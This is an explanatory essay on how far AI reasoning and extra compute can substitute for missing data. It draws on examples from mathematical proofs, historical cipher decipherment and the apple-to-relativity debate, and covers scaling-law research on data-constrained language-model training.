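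The missing piece was an argument, apparently a very long one. Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then moved the search to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but still have little idea why.

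Machines also sped up the work of checking. OpenAI verified its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that doing this by hand would have taken about 132,800 person-hours. That estimate rests on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even if the guess were ten times too high, the work would have taken about 13,280 person-hours.

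In mathematics, the material at hand includes a few centuries of other people's ideas, so none of these systems started from bare axioms. For example, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's work on Navier–Stokes built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

### Old ciphers and finished programs

Historical ciphers are closer to ordinary research, because the answer depends on what survives in archives. In September 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter that Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, had sent to Marshal Marmont in 1809. The model deciphered it in six hours. Church told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that a wrong key has "essentially zero chance" of producing coherent and historically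 consistent text. Shannon made the same point about long messages.

The letter was already in an online academic archive. Historians could have read it by older methods, but that might have taken weeks, and they had more important things to do. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church said in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). So the missing input was labour, and machine reasoning substituted for it.

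*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes a puzzle of 64 numbers that Sir Thomas Urquhart printed in a book in 1653. Earlier solvers had assumed that the key lay outside the book. Fable took 44 minutes to discover that the book itself was the key, which decoded the numbers into a rhyming royalist prayer. Jaff thinks the main obstacle had been human attention, since somebody had to care enough to spend days on obscure material that might lead nowhere. But he had also spent months trying to get other models to solve an unsolved cipher, without a verified success, so persistence alone probably wasn't enough.

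In other cases the solvers also needed new material. Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent five coded messages in February 1944 that people had tried to decode for decades. Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, decoded all five in September with the help of several AI models. He first found a similar message in the US Coast Guard archives, according to Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026). Comparing the texts led him and the models to the key, which came from a Dutch prayer book of 1893. It is unclear whether the models could have succeeded without the extra message. A success like this shouldn't count as reasoning replacing data, because the solver also found new data.

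Finished computer programs are a clearer case. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and software called a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Hobbyists have long worked backwards from old video games to recover usable source code, a job that took teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 they were using AI reasoning in place of that labour, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the job suits AI agents because a computer can check the rebuilt code against the original game.

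Source code rebuilt from a compiled program may differ from what the programmers wrote. Compilers usually discard comments and many of the names the programmers chose, and many different source texts can produce the same program. An AI system can make up sensible names and comments, but it can't recover the originals unless they survive somewhere else.

### The ciphers that stay unread

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a well-known list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the AFP news agency in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less data relevant to them.

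In 1574 the French ambassador Charles de Danzay wrote a letter with a coded paragraph. Tomokiyo, who recounts the case on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), thought the paragraph might be too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov read it after finding another of Danzay's letters, from 1578, with the decipherment written in the margin. The second letter provided data without which reasoning might not have solved the paragraph at all.

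Sometimes the material at hand answers only part of a problem. According to Languagehat's *Perwich letter deciphered*, codebreakers read the spelled-out text of the Perwich letter of 1670 but couldn't crack the numbers that stood for people and places, which they could interpret only from the historical context. A number that appears once or twice could stand for almost any name. Fable read all but nine letters of Urquhart's second, longer puzzle, and reported that resolving those nine would require a physical copy of the 1652 book or a modern edition. Urquhart or his printer may have made a mistake there, in which case even the book might not help.

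Even a long ciphertext can remain unsolved. The Voynich manuscript, a 15th-century book in an unknown script, is far longer than the unicity distance of any simple cipher, yet Wikipedia's *List of ciphertexts* still classed it as unsolved in June 2026. Nobody knows what type of cipher it uses, or whether it is a cipher at all. Some supposed ciphers may be meaningless gibberish. Foxon's *Artificial neural network for hoax cryptogram identification* mentions this suggestion about the Dorabella cryptogram, and compares the statistics of 10,000 English texts with those of 10,000 random ones to look for signs of a hoax.

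Codebreakers failed for 35 years to solve the last part of Kryptos, a 97-character passage on a sculpture at CIA headquarters, even after its creator, Jim Sanborn, published hints. In September 2025 two writers found the deciphered text, but not the method, among his papers in a public archive. Richard Bean, who has studied the puzzle, suspects that Sanborn made errors in the encryption. People had sent Sanborn tens of thousands of proposed solutions, many of them meaningless text from AI systems, and he began charging $50 to look at one.

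A model asked a question that the material doesn't settle will usually still produce an answer, and that answer may look good. Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* therefore sorts ciphers by whether anyone could confirm a claimed solution. Jaff had told Fable to avoid ciphers that "could support many plausible answers". In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) similarly advises choosing problems for AI by asking whether the data is fully digitised and, above all, whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. This is sensible, but it means that people picked the problems behind these successes partly because the material seemed to settle the answer, so the successes are weak evidence about how many historical puzzles reasoning could solve.

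### Determined, but too costly to compute

Modern encryption is hard to classify because a short encrypted message can contain enough information to determine the key, even when finding the key is impractical. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and the message is ordinary English, stored at 8 bits per character. About 6.5 of those 8 bits are redundant, so roughly 20 encrypted characters are enough to determine the key. A computer that tested a trillion keys a second would still need about ten billion billion years to try them all. With a 256-bit key, energy is also an obstacle. Because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, merely counting through the keys on a conventional computer at room temperature would take more energy than a trillion Suns give off in ten billion years.

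When the answer is in an encrypted message and no method much better than trying every key is available, the question resembles an undetermined one in practice, since nobody will get the answer either way. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the message then contains practically no usable information for any observer who could exist.

That last condition matters a great deal, because the best method can be far faster than the obvious one. The same computer would need about 13 million years to try every key of a simple substitution cipher, yet people solve these ciphers for fun because they don't try every key. Confidence in RSA, a widely used form of encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, comes from decades of failed attempts to find a fast method. In late November 2026 rumours spread that AI companies had found one, though the evidence was scant, according to Newsroom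 America's (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

When the answer is already in the material at hand, reasoning can help by finding a better method, though one may not exist. Some problems have no general method. Every computer program either stops eventually or runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine which for every program.

Cryptiana describes the worry that governments and others are already storing encrypted messages they can't read, in the hope that quantum computers will break the encryption, perhaps in the 2030s. This could work for messages protected by RSA, which can in principle be recovered with enough computation. It would be pointless with a one-time pad unless whoever stored the message also expected to find the key, because the encrypted text alone doesn't determine what the message says.

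## Working out a theory from few observations

Scientists rarely have evidence as conclusive as a long ciphertext. They usually have measurements that many theories could explain, and have to decide which theories to take seriously. People interested in AI have argued for years about how few measurements a sufficiently good reasoner would need, and the usual example is a falling apple.

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about the dangers of AI, is set in a world where the average person is about as clever as today's gifted students. The stars start to flicker in a pattern that seems to be a picture of another universe, containing about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and after three of them physicists have worked out a good part of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that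 even Einstein was nowhere near efficient in using his data. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from one frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

### The argument for three frames

Yudkowsky's first premise is that people waste most of the evidence they see. Someone who watches an apple fall thinks about it for a moment, whereas a civilisation of Einsteins could spend ten years on each video frame. It could also invent the mathematics it needed without data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it.

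He also assumes that the laws of physics are simple, and that a good reasoner would favour simple laws from the start. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves that weight.

The last premise is that a small amount of data can single out one hypothesis from a vast number. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a thousand well-chosen bits could make a hypothesis with a prior probability of $2^{-1000}$ the most likely one, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

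The weak point is "well-chosen". Let G be general relativity, N Newton's theory of gravity and D the frames. Then the odds between the two theories after seeing the frames are

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=2^{-(K_G-K_N)}\times\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid N)}$$

The first factor compares how probable the two theories are before any frames are seen, and it favours the simpler one. The second compares how well they predict the frames. For an apple that falls one metre, the positions predicted by Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly $2\times10^{-16}$ metres, less than the width of a proton. No webcam could detect that, so the second factor is 1, even after a million frames. If general relativity takes 50 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, its odds start at about one in a quadrillion and stay there.

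### What the frames leave open

The main critic of the apple claim, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, published a long investigation of it in 2023. Titotal agrees that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, it could guess that the world contains solid three-dimensional objects. A third frame would let it start thinking about acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, and frame 21 contains almost nothing new.

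The frames also fit many theories of why the apple falls. The ground might push or pull on everything equally. Objects might accelerate unless something stops them. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, and a reasoner that prefers simple theories would have little reason to assume that such an object exists.

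A second apple makes Newton's theory look even less likely, because the two fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. They do attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure such a force in the 18th century, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

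A reasoner that had already settled on attraction between masses would still have to find out how it weakens with distance. A one-metre fall reveals little about this, because the Earth's gravity changes by only about 3 parts in 10 million over that distance. Choosing general relativity over Newton's theory takes even better instruments. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could measure only during an eclipse.

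titotal's post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The software that drew them contained neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he called general relativity only "a hypothesis", and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". titotal explicitly argues against a stronger claim, that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, and finds the weaker reading uninteresting because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. The weaker reading does seem uninteresting if "under consideration" only means being somewhere on the list of hypotheses, since Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives.

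An intermediate reading would matter more. Suppose the machine ranked general relativity among the first thousand theories worth testing. It still couldn't tell whether the theory was true, but it could direct observers to Mercury and to starlight near the Sun, which might save decades of less useful observations. titotal also thinks an AI system could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results.

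Yudkowsky's own story fits this reading better than the slogan about the apple does. After the first picture, physicists have two leading theories. The second picture eliminates one, and the third forces a major revision of the other. Much later, the humans persuade the senders to give them internet access and read the senders' physics papers, so even a world of Einsteins with ages to think ends up acquiring other people's experimental results.

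### What Einstein had to work with

The accelerating spaceship, one of titotal's rival explanations for the apple, was close to Einstein's starting point. In 1907 he realised that someone in a closed lift can't tell whether things fall because of gravity or because the lift is accelerating upwards. He later called this idea, the equivalence principle, the happiest thought of his life. Galileo Unbound's *The Light in Einstein’s Elevator* explains that Newton's formula gives no force on light, because light has no mass. But a beam that crosses an accelerating lift appears to curve downwards, because the floor rises to meet it. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, gravity must bend light too.

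Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes Einstein's evidence for general relativity in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, which is why everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory had one known failure, Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. Einstein was motivated more by a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly at any distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields, and Einstein's special relativity ruled out influences faster than light.

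Einstein got a long way from there by reasoning, but he made mistakes. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight and got about half the correct value. Astronomers hoped to check this at an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. Meanwhile he and Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician friend, had found the right tool, Riemann's measure of curvature, and had come close to the final equations. They dropped their candidate equations because they wrongly concluded that these didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. He then spent about two years on a worse theory.

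In November 1915, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem, Einstein submitted four papers in four weeks. The third, on November 18, correctly accounted for Mercury's orbit. The fourth contained the finished equations:

$$R_{ik}-\tfrac{1}{2}g_{ik}R=-\kappa T_{ik}$$

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. Arthur Eddington made his eclipse measurements four years after Einstein published the equations.

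General relativity may be the best historical example of reasoning in place of new measurements. Correcting the 1913 mistake took no new data, and a good checker of algebra might have saved Einstein much of two years. But although he had few anomalies to explain, he had many observations to draw on. Newton's law summarised centuries of astronomy, and Einstein required his theory to agree with it wherever gravity was weak. A webcam a thousand pixels high can compare the fall of two apples to about one part in a thousand, a million times less precisely than the experiments he relied on. The result that reassured him in November 1915 came from many decades of observing Mercury.

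### Can language models make the jump?

Zahavy uses this history to argue that today's large language models couldn't have invented general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction means working out what follows from given rules, and induction means finding a rule that fits many examples. Abduction means proposing a new explanation for something puzzling, sometimes with new basic assumptions, or axioms.

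Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and would more likely have added a hypothetical planet like Vulcan than revised its account of space and time. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy calls the "jump". Einstein made it by imagining how it would feel to fall, and Zahavy thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of this because they have only text. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable.

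Zahavy concedes that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that AI could find mistakes like Einstein's in 1913. He also thinks AI could find the contradiction between electromagnetism and Newtonian physics, much as it finds a bug in a program. If so, a system can detect that something is wrong without prediction errors. It would still have to come up with a repair, but Zahavy doesn't show that this takes more than proposing many candidates and testing them against what physicists already know. His case for physical sensation rests largely on Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking, and his position paper reports no experiment.

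AI's record since January has made "structurally incapable" harder to defend, at least in mathematics. Google DeepMind presented the paper in July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. By the end of that month, as 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) recounts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had produced a three-page proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about half a century. The Jacobian counterexample and November's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came after Zahavy's paper.

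He could reply that all of this is deduction from fixed axioms, which he had already granted. That is mostly fair, but finding a long proof also involves inventing useful concepts. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a genuine conceptual advance. He says the model introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. His comments appear in 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

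Physics provides less evidence. In February OpenAI announced a result about particle amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. According to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026), people identified the problem and a model found a simpler and more general formula. That work is useful, but it falls far short of a new principle like Einstein's.

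### A different law for every solar system

Zahavy also cites *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the positions of planets in many simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately. To test whether it had learned why planets move as they do, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the masses of the planet and its star, divided by the square of the distance between them. The forces the model predicted implied a nonsensical formula, which was different for each portion of the data. The model seemed to have learned a set of separate rules of thumb.

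The design of the experiment may explain part of this. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins covering 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that removing the bins did not produce Newton's physics until the experimenters also cut the model's history to two positions. With a long history, a transformer can fit the shape of the orbit and extend it, roughly as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Two positions give only a location and a velocity, so the model has to work out the force. The shorter history led the model to Newton's law, but the experimenters chose two positions because they knew his theory.

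Earlier work had a similar limitation. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a system that recovered Newton's formula from the real movements of the Sun, planets and moons, and also estimated their masses. Its designers had built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that gravity is the same in every direction, and they say it wouldn't have worked without these.

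These results bear most directly on Yudkowsky's second premise. His ideal reasoner strongly prefers simple laws that apply everywhere. An ordinary transformer doesn't seem to be biased toward such laws, even after training on plenty of accurate data. But the orbit model was trained only on orbits, and it couldn't write down a formula and check it. A leading language model can write and check formulas, but its training data already includes Newton's laws.

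### Models that have never heard of Einstein

One way around this is to train a language model only on old text. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi that someone train a model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. Einstein had published the equivalence principle by then, so a complete 1911 library would include the idea that Zahavy says a language model can't reach. The model would still have to work out the rest of the theory, which took Einstein another four years. Passing would be impressive, but it wouldn't show whether a model could arrive at the equivalence principle itself.

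Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something harder with a much smaller system. His GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *GPT-1905* describes a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that stops just before special relativity.

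Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked it to explain them. Once it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But 张 reports that it mostly failed, producing plausible period physics with little sign of understanding. Hla also supplied the jump towards general relativity by giving the model the thought experiment with the lift. It still didn't reach the theory, because it was too weak for the steps that come afterwards. Zahavy expects a modern model to manage those steps.

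In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. General relativity was already 15 years old by then, so they want to test the model on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's theory of computation. So far it can write very simple computer programs after seeing a few examples. In its best-known success, it worked out how to decode a cipher from the program that encodes it, by changing a plus sign to a minus.

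Keeping later knowledge out of the training text was difficult. Libraries misdate books, and new editions of old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Even so, its answer to The Decoder, reported in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, was that a second world war was unlikely. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a newer model, TypewriterLM, and a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If events after the cut-off are no more surprising to a model than earlier ones, its training text probably included them. Asking a modern model to pretend it's 1911 doesn't reliably work either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

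A leak would make a success hard to trust, but it makes a failure slightly more informative, because the model failed even with some help. Still, models of this size should be expected to fail. Training talkie took about $2\times10^{22}$ calculations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. That is roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Models of that size and era trained on modern text made no discoveries in physics either, even though that text covered relativity. Levine and colleagues planned a model at GPT-3's level for the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest models of its kind.

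Old text is scarce and often in poor condition. When Levine and colleagues trained models on standard machine transcriptions of old pages, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as they did from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Machine transcription probably garbles equations more than prose. Both projects used mainly English text, though Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering published in German. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far behind the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

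Those systems are also much better at physics than their earlier test scores suggested. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. The small historical models are therefore a poor guide to what a frontier model could do with the evidence of 1911, but nobody can remove a frontier model's knowledge of later discoveries to test this.

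Experimenters can instead invent physics that nobody has written about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests leading models in three worlds with different physical laws. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, which will have been in the models' training data. In the hardest, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second, including heat, rotation and orbital motion. Memory of real physics would mislead a model there, so it has to reason from that world's rules or observations. Its task is still easier than Einstein's, because the experimenters chose the law and made sure it has visible effects.

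## Computing power in place of training data

Children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while many large language models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is at least ten thousand times as many. Children also seem to improve in sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill from little data. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) found that children pick up words faster the more language they have heard. Language models get the same proportional return on extra text however much they have already seen, even when they train on speech addressed to children. Children also see and touch things and get answers to their questions, so counting words probably exaggerates the gap in data.

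AI companies have coped by collecting more text, but the supply is growing slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3%, while the compute that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can use the extra compute to train a bigger model, go over the same text again or produce new data, and these options have quite different limits.

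### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 a team at DeepMind measured how far a bigger model can make up for less text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants.

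The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used the same amount of compute, but had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in roughly equal proportion.

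The formula also shows what happens when they can't. With the constants published in 2022 (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), Chinchilla's loss is

$$1.69+0.08+0.16\approx 1.94$$

Now suppose that only a tenth of the text is available, or 140 billion tokens. The data term rises by about 0.15, from 0.16 to 0.31. A bigger model can reduce only the parameter term, which starts at about 0.08, so even an infinitely large model would do worse than Chinchilla did. An increase of 0.15 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 14% less probability.

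The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. Their estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the parameter term is still about 0.08, but cutting the text tenfold adds only about 0.10. The conclusion still holds, but only by a margin of 0.02, which the uncertainty in the fit could erase.

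The margin matters less than how steeply the cost rises on the way there. With the 2024 constants, a developer who wants to match Chinchilla's loss with less text needs the following:

| Text available | Model size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| One fifth | 48 times | 10 times |
| One seventh | about 9,000 times | about 1,250 times |
| One tenth | no size is enough | – |

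Compute replaces text fairly easily at first and then hardly at all, much like reasoning in the earlier examples with a bottleneck. The resemblance is close because α and β are nearly equal. If both were 0.36, the law could be rewritten as a constant-elasticity function, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.74 between model size and text. Model size and text would then be complements, though less strict ones than machines and workers seem to be.

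### Going over the same text again

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model is trained on each piece of text once, which was normal practice in 2022. But when text is scarce, developers can train a model on the same text more than once.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much rereading helps. In one comparison, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. To describe the declining value of further passes, they replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data:

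$$D'=U+U\,R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes over the text are worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

In the worked example, ten passes over 140 billion tokens would then count as nearly 1.1 trillion fresh tokens, so the data term would rise by less than 0.01 instead of 0.10, with no more compute than Chinchilla used. That is too optimistic, partly because Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters when a model is very large for its text. Their formula also leaves out overfitting, which they saw in their experiments. With too many passes, a model can start to memorise accidents of the training text and predict new text less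 well.

Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by comparing each model trained on repeated text with two others, one trained on the same text once and one trained on the same total amount of fresh text. Their main set of models had 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about $2.7(D/N)^{0.24}$ passes, where D now includes the repeats. For Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is between five and six passes, so the ten passes in the worked example would be well past that point.

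In this setup, adding compute eventually raised the loss. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 passes over the data, and a larger model or longer training did worse. In a separate set of runs on 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. Larger models can learn more from each pass, but they can also memorise more of the data.

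### Unlimited compute, 200 million tokens

Overfitting depends on how a developer trains the model, and the usual settings suit plentiful text. Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. The standard approach reached a loss of about 3.75 with the best choice of model size and number of passes over the text.

Their first improvement was to strengthen weight decay, a penalty that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, so that the model needs a good reason to make any of them large. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Bigger models now kept getting better, with a projected limit of 3.43. (Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner prefers simple explanations from the start, and weight decay gives a neural network a crude version of that preference.)

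Next they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Models that start from different random numbers pick up different patterns and make different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of the mistakes out. They projected that an ensemble of unlimited models, each of unlimited size, would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

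The 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, made by stacking one fitted curve on another. The best group that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much text would. Those five models have 35 parameters between them for every token of text, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the advantage persists with more text. But Chinchilla was trained on nearly 900 times as many tokens, and leading models now use more.

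In one experiment, researchers trained a model, had it write new text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the new text. The second model predicted web text better than the first. Processing can't add information, a rule known as the data-processing inequality, so the second model had no information about the web that the first lacked. The first must therefore have left some of the information in the original text unused. Theorists suggest that the second model in effect combines what it learns from the text with what the first model learned, as an ensemble does.

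Later work supports the view that poor training settings explain much of the harm from extra compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law and found that strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on 100 million tokens. With fixed settings, the loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as compute increased. With ensembles and settings adjusted to each model's size, the loss kept falling up to the largest compute budget tested, but slowly. Going from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ calculations lowered it from 3.27 to just under 3.20.

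*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) matched a strong ensemble with far fewer passes over the text by building up a varied population of models, so some of this compute may have been wasted. All these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. They show that developers can now get several times more out of a given text, but not thousands of times more.

### When more compute still helps

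In July 2026 Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, proposed a law for deciding which input is holding a model back. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and added up to 120 billion "derived" tokens by repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones. Their compute-data law is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}$$

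Here D is the amount of fresh text, D′ is the amount of derived text, and η (eta) is the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one, from 0 to 1. As a developer adds derived text, η falls, and its total contribution, ηD′, levels off at some multiple of D.

Training is compute-bound while spending more compute on the same text still lowers the loss. Once the loss levels off, training is data-bound, and a model of that size needs fresh text to improve. If there is already so much fresh text that adding more would make no difference, training is model-bound, and only a larger model will help. Compute spent on repeating text can therefore replace data only in the compute-bound regime. Qin and colleagues found that this regime shrinks as models grow. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted values imply that repetition can add at most about 14 times the original text for a model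 of 30 million parameters, but only about 4 times for one of 600 million.

Extending the law to a 70-billion-parameter model with 140 billion tokens gives a limit of about 1.5 times. Repetition would then reduce the tenfold shortage in the worked example to a fourfold one. This is a guess, since the model is more than 100 times larger than any trained in the study, but it is much less optimistic than the guess from the 2023 formula.

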